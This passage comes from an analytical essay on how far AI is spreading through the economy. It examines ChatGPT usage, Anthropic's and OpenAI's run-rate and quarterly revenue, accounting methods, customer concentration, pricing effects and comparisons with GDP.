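
Payment data have other flaws, which partly offset each other. Ramp's data leave out employees' personal subscriptions and can't isolate the cost of AI bundled into ordinary office software, but they include subscriptions that firms have forgotten to cancel. The index also counts firms rather than users, so a company with 500 employees counts as a buyer even if it pays for only one $20 subscription.

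Ramp's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many American businesses use AI. Changes in it are more useful, as long as Ramp's mix of customers stays similar, because purchase records do not depend on the wording of a survey question or on who answers it. The amount each firm spends would be more useful still. A company that moves from ten chatbot licences to a system that handles all its customers' complaints was already a buyer, so only its spending would change.

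### From a billion users to reorganised work

A billion weekly users is good evidence that AI is easy to access. People in most countries can open ChatGPT on a phone they already own, and eleven out of twelve users pay nothing. AI therefore avoids the wait to replace old equipment that slowed electrification, but easy access is little evidence that firms are reorganising their work.

Such wide access can still involve only a small share of the world's work, as a rough calculation shows. In June 2025 people sent about 716 million work messages a day through ChatGPT's individual plans. If each message accompanied ten minutes of work, which is probably an overestimate, ChatGPT was involved in about 120 million hours of work a day. That is about 0.6% of the hours worked by the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, assuming they average 40 hours a week. Business plans, rival products and another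 eighteen months of growth would all raise the figure, but it would have to rise about fortyfold to reach a quarter.

OpenAI's executives have drawn a similar distinction. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Friar (2026), made "practical adoption" the company's focus for 2026, on the view that everyday use had fallen behind what the technology could do. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December memo that weekly users are a proxy that still has to be turned into revenue. Companies preparing to sell shares have their own reasons to talk about revenue, but this is a fair description of what user counts measure.

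The slower growth in users is equally weak evidence against the fast scenario. *AI 2027* depends on agents doing large amounts of work, and a firm could hand much of its accounting to agents without adding anyone to ChatGPT's weekly total. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, which are built for such work, together had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, equivalent to about 3% of ChatGPT's audience. If firms begin to reorganise around agents, the number of people using these products, and especially the amount of work each person gives them, should rise well before there is any effect on ChatGPT's total of 1.2 billion.

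## What frontier developers earn and how they count it

A developer's revenue depends on how many customers it has and how much each pays, so it can keep rising after the number of users levels off. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. Headlines usually give run-rate revenue, which scales the revenue of a short recent period up to a full year. The latest such figures are $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI.

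Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November, made detailed accounts of the company's finances public for the first time. OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from its executives or from leaks to journalists.

### Anthropic's run-rate revenue

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Growth per month since the previous figure |
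|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 24% |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 16% |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 37% |
| 6 April 2026 | $30 billion | 55% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 40% |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 14% |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | 4% to 5% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

The first figure is Anthropic's own, and the second comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Willison (2026) quotes the company's announcements from the end of 2025 to May 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* gives the July figure. The last two come from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026), and Ehsan calculated the September figure. As with ChatGPT's user counts, rounding makes the monthly growth rates approximate.

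Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew fastest between February and May 2026, when it more than tripled in about three months. Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, credits the rise since the end of 2025 mainly to business customers and to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Growth slowed sharply in August and September, then picked up in October.

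In May, Reuters Breakingviews published the formula behind these figures, which Willison (2026) quotes, and Anthropic later set it out in its prospectus:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Usage fees depend on how much work customers give the models, while subscribers pay a fixed price each month. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. Every 28-day period also has four weekends, so an extra weekend, when offices are closed, can't distort the figure.

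Suppose a developer collects $4 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $1 billion in monthly subscriptions. Its run-rate revenue is 13 × 4 + 12 × 1, or $64 billion. If usage fees are 10% higher over the next 28 days, the company collects an extra $0.4 billion, but its run-rate revenue rises by $5.2 billion.

One customer's overspending can noticeably raise a developer's run-rate revenue. Willison repeats an anonymous consultant's account, first published by Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use of Claude. If the story is true, that bill added about $6 billion to Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which was $47 billion at the time, although the client presumably set limits afterwards.

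Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run-rate revenue is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard accounting rules, and that nobody outside the company has verified the internal data behind it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The prospectus also warns, according to Ehsan, that the figure can swing with holidays and can include fees from customers whom Anthropic later finds to be breaking its usage policies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic estimated such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026.

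### Why $17 billion a quarter is not $81 billion a year

Recognized revenue is the revenue a company records for a completed period under accounting rules. Multiplying Anthropic's quarterly recognized revenue for 2026 by four allows a comparison with its run-rate series.

| Quarter of 2026 | Recognized revenue | Times four | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.73 billion | $18.9 billion | about 135% |
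| April to June | $11.56 billion | $46.2 billion | 144% |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $67.8 billion | 47% |

The first-quarter revenue figure comes from *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), and the other two come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter growth rate is an estimate because it relies on a rounded 2025 total.

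Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion, $13 billion less than the run-rate revenue of $81 billion for 31 October. The lower figure is based on average revenue over July, August and September, so it describes the business in mid-August. The higher one is based on four weeks in October, when customers were spending more.

The two measures agree closely when their dates match. The run-rate revenue figures for the end of July and the end of September each reflect the four weeks around the middle of that month. Interpolating between them gives a run rate of about $68 billion for mid-August.

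This agreement answers some of the doubts about Anthropic's earlier announcements. Willison notes that the technology writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion announced in April. Willison himself thought the numbers were probably honest, because Anthropic published them while raising money and lying to investors would be securities fraud. The accounts have since supported his view, as Anthropic could hardly have earned $11.56 billion between April and June if customers had been spending at a much lower rate than it announced.

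Run-rate revenue still gives a misleading idea of how much a fast-growing company has earned. If it grows by a steady percentage from A to B over a year, the revenue for that year is:

(B − A) / ln(B / A)

Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Growth at a constant percentage rate would have produced about $3.6 billion in revenue for the year. The company actually earned about $4.6 billion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Revenue was higher because growth was faster in the first half of the year, but it was still only about half of the $9 billion run-rate that Anthropic reported in December.

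Annualized revenue seems useful for tracking adoption because it reflects changes in customers' spending within weeks, whereas quarterly accounts appear a month or more after the quarter ends. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compares investors' focus on it to studying a kindergartner's report card, which seems too harsh for this purpose. But the annualized figure of $81 billion is far more than customers have paid over the past year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

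### Slower growth at Anthropic

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the amount added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter is still fast by ordinary standards and would multiply revenue more than fourfold if it lasted a year.

Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates in the amended prospectus that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

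Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers several other reasons. Users disliked some of Anthropic's models, its Fable model raised concerns about how long the company keeps customers' data, and OpenAI's competing Astra model was impressive. Some observers also think business use falls over the summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter, and the October figure fits that prediction, though one month is not much evidence.

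The slowdown was also more abrupt than the quarterly growth rate shows. Much of the 47% came from customers who had increased their spending in May, June and July. In August and September, run-rate revenue rose by only 4% to 5% a month, or about 14% a quarter. It then rose by 14% in October alone, equivalent to nearly 50% a quarter. Forecasts for 2027 would therefore differ greatly depending on whether they extended the trend from September or from October.

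According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run-rate revenue will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly, and gives no forecast. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk before they sell shares, but this slowdown is close to certain, because at October's pace run-rate revenue would pass $1 trillion by the end of 2028.

If customers instead kept spending at October's rate through December, Anthropic would earn about $20 billion in the fourth quarter, 19% more than in the third. Its next quarterly accounts will therefore probably show healthy growth even if their spending stopped rising in October.

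### OpenAI's plateau

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Friar, its finance chief. It reached $40 billion by August 2026 and about $50 billion at the end of September. At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal article based on anonymous sources and cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

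The size of that shortfall fits OpenAI's other targets. In October it expected to approach $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have taken it past $62 billion by the end of November, and the actual figure of $50 billion is 20% less than that. OpenAI would have to grow by 40% in December to reach the target.

OpenAI's formula is less clear than Anthropic's, and the company declined to explain it to Forlini. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from active subscriptions combined with a projection, based on recent data, of the coming year's usage. If that is right, the result depends partly on OpenAI's assumptions about its customers.

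OpenAI's quarterly revenue is more informative. It rose nearly 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter, up 18%, which implies about $5.7 billion for the first. If OpenAI earns $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, a quarter of its current annualized revenue, its total for 2026 will be about $35 billion. OpenAI expected about that much in October, according to unnamed sources cited in 董's summary, so the plateau may hardly affect this year's revenue, but OpenAI would start 2027 with lower revenue than planned.

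The Journal's sources mostly blame the plateau on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, which disappointed some early users. One programmer who tested it was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer, but "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Landymore reports that existing customers have not been increasing their spending. This explains the plateau more directly, since a developer with many business customers can grow quickly by selling more to them, but it doesn't explain why those customers stopped spending more.

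Competition probably contributed to OpenAI's plateau. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's was flat. The well-received new models from Google and Amazon that Forlini also mentions cannot explain the plateau, which began around the start of October, because Google's came out in late November and Amazon's in December.

Price cuts could also explain the flat revenue. Dina reports that OpenAI's faster growth in the third quarter came partly from cutting prices aggressively. If prices fell again in the autumn, customers could have used the models more without paying more. OpenAI has not published figures that would test this. Its count of weekly ChatGPT users was the same in early December as in late September, so the audience did not grow while revenue stayed flat.

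OpenAI disputes that its business has stalled. It told Forlini that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter. But that quarter ended before the plateau began, so the doubling is not evidence about October or November.

Two flat months are also a short record. OpenAI's growth slowed to 18% in the second quarter before rising to nearly 50% in the third, and Anthropic had a weak August and September before a strong October. The plateau is stronger evidence that customers switch quickly between developers than that business demand for AI has reached its limit.

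### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud providers differently. Many businesses buy AI models through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where they already rent storage and computing. The cloud provider collects the payment and keeps a share. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI uses net accounting for certain partners, recording only its own share as revenue.

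If the provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and an expense of $20, while OpenAI would report revenue of $80. Both have $80 left to pay their other costs. Anthropic's gross method produces higher revenue and a lower profit margin from the same sale.

American accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on the developer's role in the sale. A developer that controls the service and is responsible for delivering it to the customer records the full price. If its partner has that role, the developer records only what the partner pays it. Mills cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who attributes the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to how each sees its role in these sales.

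In September 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI had reached $70 billion in annualized revenue. Mills later found that OpenAI had calculated this figure for investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic, and that its usual method gave $50 billion. Technology shares fell partly because of the correction, although OpenAI's business had not changed.

The accounting method affects how the two companies compare. With gross accounting, they were almost level at the end of September, at about $71 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. With net accounting, Anthropic would be well ahead, at about $64 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion. Anthropic's net figure is a guess that assumes cloud providers keep a fifth of sales through their marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of its revenue. OpenAI's figure falls further because its partners apparently keep much more of what customers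 pay.

These conversions are rough. According to 董's summary, investors who attempted them concluded they lacked the information to make them accurately. By the end of October, Anthropic had probably pulled ahead under either method, unless OpenAI's sales through partners grew while the rest of its business did not.

Investors care about net revenue because it is closer to what a developer can keep. Gross revenue is more useful for studying diffusion because it measures what customers spend. A business that pays $100 for an AI model has made the same decision whether the developer receives all of it or half. OpenAI's reported revenue therefore understates customer spending on its models by perhaps $20 billion a year.

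### Losses and what they say about prices

Large losses can mean that customers are using AI at prices that won't last. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. The company spent a little over $2 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. That spending includes research and training new models as well as answering customers, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells its answers below cost. According to Forlini, the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has about $130 billion.

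Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports that the company blames the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity that it rented at short notice, and therefore at high prices, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

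Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but this has almost nothing to do with the price of AI. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors could convert into shares became more valuable as the company did. Over the same six months its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

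Anthropic's adjusted profits suggest that businesses currently pay enough for AI to cover a frontier developer's costs. The company is counting on them to pay much more. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months from the end of September, which is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue and doesn't include staff pay.

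### Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other frontier developers belong to larger companies, which makes their AI revenue hard to isolate. Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through its cloud division, sells subscriptions to individuals, and shows advertisements beside AI-written search results. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports this income in different parts of its accounts. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 103% in a recent quarter, according to Ehsan, but that division also rents out ordinary storage and computing. One of its biggest customers is Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121.3 billion there.

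Revenue at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rose by 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon likewise does not disclose how much of that came from Anthropic. Amazon and Alphabet both own large stakes in Anthropic, and some of the money they invested has come back to them as payment for computing. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to know how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

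Microsoft discloses its income from OpenAI, which was $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI's entire revenue for that quarter was also about $10 billion, so it had to cover its other costs with investors' money. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden 2026) made a similar point in August about Microsoft's AI revenue as a whole. Much of Microsoft's reported AI revenue is therefore OpenAI's spending on computing, rather than spending by the businesses that use AI.

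Adding developers' revenue to cloud companies' AI revenue would count some money twice. If an insurer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on Amazon's computers, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but the insurer has spent only $100 on AI.

xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, is now part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. Growth in SpaceX's total revenue could come from any of these businesses. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance earn most of their money from shopping and advertising, so their totals are equally uninformative about the Qwen and Doubao assistants.

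DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that specialises in AI, may soon be easier to study. Lipschultz and Metz reported in August that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could file for a listing as early as this year. A listing would require it to publish accounts, but even complete accounts would miss some use of its models. Anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers, so a manufacturer may use them heavily without paying DeepSeek anything.

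For now, the quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI is the most useful measure of what customers pay frontier developers. Together, the two companies earned about $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $18.3 billion in the second and $27.0 billion in the third. These totals mix gross and net accounting, which affects their level more than their growth. Combined growth slowed from about 75% to 48%, while Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47%. The combined rate fell much less because OpenAI's growth sped up that quarter.

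## What developer revenue shows about use across the economy

In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18.2% in early January 2026 to 25.0% at the start of November, an increase of less than 40%. Over almost the same ten months, Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew ninefold, from $9 billion to $81 billion.

Part of the gap comes from Anthropic's gains on its main rival. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew only about two and a half times, while the two companies' combined figure grew about four and a half times, from roughly $29 billion to $131 billion. That is still far faster than the growth in the Census series. If the number of businesses paying for AI had grown in line with the Census rate, they would now be spending, on average, more than three times as much as in January. Faster adoption abroad can't explain much of this difference, since the European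 surveys show growth only a little faster than in the United States.

### Breadth and depth in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's amended prospectus contains enough detail to attempt the split for one company. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives the main figures for the 12 months to 30 September 2026. The averages and the revenue from smaller customers can be calculated from those figures.

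| | Customers paying $100,000 or more | Smaller customers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | more than 11,900 | about 40 million |
| Revenue | $26.1 billion | about $9.2 billion |
| Share of revenue | 74% | 26% |
| Average per customer | about $2.2 million | about $230 |

These figures are consistent with the quarterly accounts, which total $35.3 billion for the same 12 months. The $230 average is close to what a $20 monthly subscription costs over most of a year. But the smaller customers range from a student who subscribed for one month to a firm that paid $99,000, so most probably paid less than the average.

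A year earlier Anthropic had just over 950 of these large customers, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the prospectus. Many of the firms that brought the total to 11,900 were probably customers already, since a firm joins the group when it raises its spending from $20,000 to $200,000. The rise therefore doesn't show that eleven thousand organisations took up Claude within a year.

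Net revenue retention separates the two better. It is the amount that last year's customers pay now, divided by what they paid a year ago, and Anthropic puts it at about 900%. The company's revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier. If the retention figure compares similar periods and is typical of the whole business, that growth splits into two factors:

12.3 ≈ 9 × 1.4

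Existing customers multiplied their spending by nine, and new customers raised the total by about another 40%, so customers from a year ago would supply nearly three quarters of today's revenue. The 40% is close to the proportional growth in the share of American firms using AI, which rose from 17.3% to 25.0% over about the same year. The match is partly luck, since Anthropic sells worldwide and some of its new customers had surely used a rival's models before, but the accounts and the survey are consistent with each other.

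极客公园 notes that the 900% excludes individuals on the Pro and Max plans because a fixed monthly price can't show whether spending grows or shrinks. All subscriptions, including those sold to businesses, bring in about a fifth of revenue, so the omission is fairly small. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the figure to customers who expanded from small starting points. This is plausible, since a company that ran a $10,000 trial in 2025 could easily spend nine times as much after putting Claude into daily use in 2026. Before the filing, PitchBook's *Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated retention at 140% to 170%.

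Growth this fast can't last. If the 11,900 large customers increased their spending ninefold two more times, they would be paying Anthropic $2.1 trillion a year, more than 6% of American GDP.

Retention also counts some spread to new users as heavier use by existing customers. If a bank extends Claude from 50 programmers to 5,000 staff, Anthropic records one existing customer paying more, even though thousands of people have started using Claude. The same happens when a software company that has built Claude into its product signs up new clients.

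People also don't seem to be spending several times as many hours with AI. In the quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of American work hours involving generative AI grew by about half between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, the two developers' combined annualized revenue rose from around $7 billion to $73 billion. Even allowing for the mismatch between American hours and worldwide revenue, customers now spend several times as much per hour of work with AI.

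One likely reason is that agents now do much of the work unsupervised, and the survey doesn't count those hours. Another is that a small group of users spends far more than the rest. In the third quarter, employers paid an average of less than $75 a month for each employee on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code, the programming agent. They paid about 20 times as much for each of the top 5% of Claude Code users, according to 极客公园 (GeekPark).

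In a hypothetical office of 100 employees, 95 use Claude as a chatbot at $70 a month each, and five are heavy users of its coding agent at $1,400 each. The monthly bill is $13,650, and the five heavy users account for more than half of it. If ten of the chatbot users become heavy users of the agent instead, the bill roughly doubles to $26,950, but an adoption survey would still count one firm and 100 workers using AI.

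### Who pays, and for what

Even if all of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers were American, they would make up about 0.2% of the roughly six million US firms with employees. The organisations behind three quarters of the company's revenue are therefore too few to noticeably change the Census rate. Data on smaller customers are not much more useful for measuring how widely businesses use AI. Anthropic (2025) counted more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025, but the 40 million customers in the prospectus include individuals, so the growth in business customers cannot be calculated.

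Revenue is better evidence of depth of use, but its quality as evidence depends on who the customers are. Nolan reports that the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of some $1.7 billion each, and that none supplied more than 10%. Without them, the average large customer would have paid about $1.5 million over the year instead of $2.2 million. Sacra reports that all other customers generated 79% of revenue in the third quarter, which implies that the top five's share fell from about 29% in the first half of the year to 21%. Revenue from the other customers has therefore recently grown slightly faster than total revenue.

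Coding is a bigger problem. Patience puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue at over $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion. Coding therefore made up at least 18% of the total, since the Claude Code figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which found that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on AI models and 54% of their spending on models for coding. If those shares are right, coding's share of Anthropic's revenue is about a third larger than its share of the whole market. A reasonable guess is that coding brings in half of Anthropic's revenue, but that could be far off.

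Software developers make up only one or two percent of American workers, so half of the revenue may reflect a very large change in one small occupation. Lorica gives two reasons to doubt that other occupations will follow. First, developers have been unusually keen to adopt AI. Second, companies may want more software when it gets cheaper to write, whereas an insurer that processes claims twice as fast does not receive twice as many. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is already close to saturation, which would explain the slower growth in the third quarter. October's rebound is weak evidence against this.

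Even so, coding can hardly account for all of the growth. If coding had grown from a third of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025 to two thirds in October 2026, a bigger shift than any of these figures implies, revenue from everything else would still have risen from $6 billion to $27 billion.

The best test of use across the economy will be Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic released as a preview in January 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that adoption of Cowork "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same age. But $75 a month is $900 a year, between 1% and 2% of a typical American full-time salary. At that price, few employers can have handed over much of an office worker's job.

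Some of Anthropic's customers are AI companies that build its models into products they sell. A contract-review service might charge a law firm $100 and pay Anthropic $30 of it, so Anthropic's revenue understates what the law firm spends on AI. If the service is a start-up that pays Anthropic $150 for every $100 it charges, its investors are covering the difference, and some of the demand will disappear when they stop. No published figure shows how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from each kind of customer.

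These customers can also leave quickly. According to Sacra, the contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, and the coding company Cursor based one of its own models on a Chinese model. Either move could reduce Anthropic's revenue without anyone using AI less.

Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew from about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. The buyers are ordinary organisations, so these sales are as good a sign of use as direct sales.

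Critics of AI finance worry about circular spending, in which money moves from investors to AI developers and back. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, supply it and resell its models, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

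This arrangement can inflate Amazon's cloud sales but not, directly, Anthropic's revenue, because Anthropic is the buyer. An investor would inflate Anthropic's revenue only by buying Claude with money it would not otherwise have spent. Any investor doing this on a scale that mattered would almost certainly be one of the five largest customers, so their 25% is a rough upper limit on this effect too. Anthropic also depends less on investors' money than it did. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company took in about $3.45 billion more from its operations than it spent on them and on equipment.

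Accounts that Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules matter less. They brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 5% to 7% of revenue. Closing all of them would cost the company about half of what it gained in October. Some of these customers may have been doing useful work in ways that broke Anthropic's commercial terms, and that work would still count as use of AI.

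Subtracting the top five customers, then 7% of the remainder for rule-breaking, then half of what is left for coding reduces October's run-rate revenue from $81 billion to about $28 billion. The deductions overlap, so the true figure is probably higher. Even $28 billion is about three times the previous December's $9 billion before any deductions. Spending outside coding by a broad group of customers therefore seems to have grown, but much more slowly than total revenue.

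### How prices distort revenue

Revenue is usage multiplied by price, and prices have been falling. Developers charge businesses by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which token prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July 2026. If prices fell by 25% and a customer's bill stayed the same, that customer would be using a third more tokens.

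Token counts are a poor measure of work done, because an agent may need a hundred times as many tokens as a chatbot to finish a job, and a better model may need fewer than a worse one. The cost of a completed task is more useful. Anthropic estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If so, a company that switched models could get two thirds more work done on the same budget. Customers do switch quickly. Lorica notes that models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of third-quarter revenue.

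Price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, only about 3.5% of the total. But this figure probably leaves out savings from models that do the same task with fewer tokens, so it underestimates the growth in use that revenue doesn't reflect.

A lower price can also create new use. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, so use had to rise fivefold for revenue to stay level. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen studied traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter and found that use of Luna rose about fourteenfold and revenue from it rose by 34%, according to Benzinga.

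Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Fourteen times the use at a fifth of the price should have brought in 2.8 times the revenue, an increase of 180%. The analysts may have compared different weeks, or customers may have bought mostly the cheaper kinds of token. The episode is decent evidence that buyers respond to price. But changing models on OpenRouter is easy, so some of the extra traffic must have come from Luna's competitors, which makes the episode weak evidence about how much total use of AI increased.

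Some AI use no longer shows up in American developers' revenue. DoorDash and Airbnb have started using Chinese models to control their AI bills. If they do the same work as before for a fraction of the money, combined revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI falls even as AI continues to spread through the economy.

Prices below cost create the opposite error. If a developer charges $20 for a service that costs $40 to provide, people will use it for things that are not worth $40 to them, and they will stop if the price doubles. This was a serious concern about Anthropic in early 2025, when its spending on computing was 251% of its revenue. That ratio fell to 48% by the second quarter of 2026 and was about 58% in the third. Since the spending includes training new models, Anthropic's customers as a group now pay clearly more than it costs to answer them. Individual plans could still lose money, especially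 fixed-price plans with heavy users.

Demand for OpenAI's products is more doubtful. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder. Investors covered about 60% of OpenAI's costs that year, including research and training, compared with about half in the third quarter of 2026. Serving customers is also getting cheaper. OpenAI told Benzinga's sources that it had cut the cost of running GPT-5.6 by 20%.

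### Spending, output and benefit

A developer's revenue overstates its contribution to GDP, because national accounts measure value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. In the third quarter Anthropic sold $17.0 billion of AI and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, most of it bought from others. Its value added was probably not much more than $7 billion, before subtracting the fees that cloud marketplaces keep. The suppliers' share also counts towards GDP, but as their value added.

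AI developers' sales to businesses may add nothing to GDP. If a law firm pays $100 for Claude but serves the same clients for the same fees, its value added falls by $100, while the combined value added of Anthropic and its suppliers rises by $100. Total output grows only if the firm produces more, or if it produces the same amount with fewer resources and the freed resources are used elsewhere.

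Revenue is also a poor measure of what customers gain. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman of OpenAI called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". By contrast, the accounting firm PwC reports that AI helped cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, which could be worth many times what the AI cost. People who use ChatGPT for free also benefit but add nothing to subscription revenue.

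Still, customers who get no benefit from AI can usually stop paying for it. Lorica points out that many of Anthropic's large customers can reduce their spending without waiting for a contract to run out. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. Repeated payments under such terms suggest that most buyers expect some benefit, although executives may also keep paying for fear of falling behind competitors. Revenue doesn't show whether AI has raised output per worker or changed employment.

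### Small beside the economy

The $131 billion is tiny compared with whole economies. The table uses rounded totals for GDP and telecoms, and estimates Amazon's annual cloud revenue as four times its third-quarter figure.

| Compared with | Size per year | $131 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP | about $32 trillion | 0.4% |
| World GDP | about $120 trillion | 0.1% |
| Telecoms services worldwide | roughly $1.5 trillion | 9% |
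| Amazon's cloud division | $184 billion | 71% |

The two developers together are approaching the size of the largest cloud provider, but remain far smaller than the telecoms industry. The American share is an overestimate, because many of their customers live elsewhere. The run rate is also higher than actual payments, which came to about $56 billion for the two companies in the first nine months of 2026. Some of the total has little to do with paid work, because some individuals pay for AI to use at home. Businesses supplied a little over 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March, so up to $30 billion of its current $50 billion could come from individuals. But the $131 billion total leaves out Google, the Chinese developers and the part of OpenAI's sales that its partners keep.

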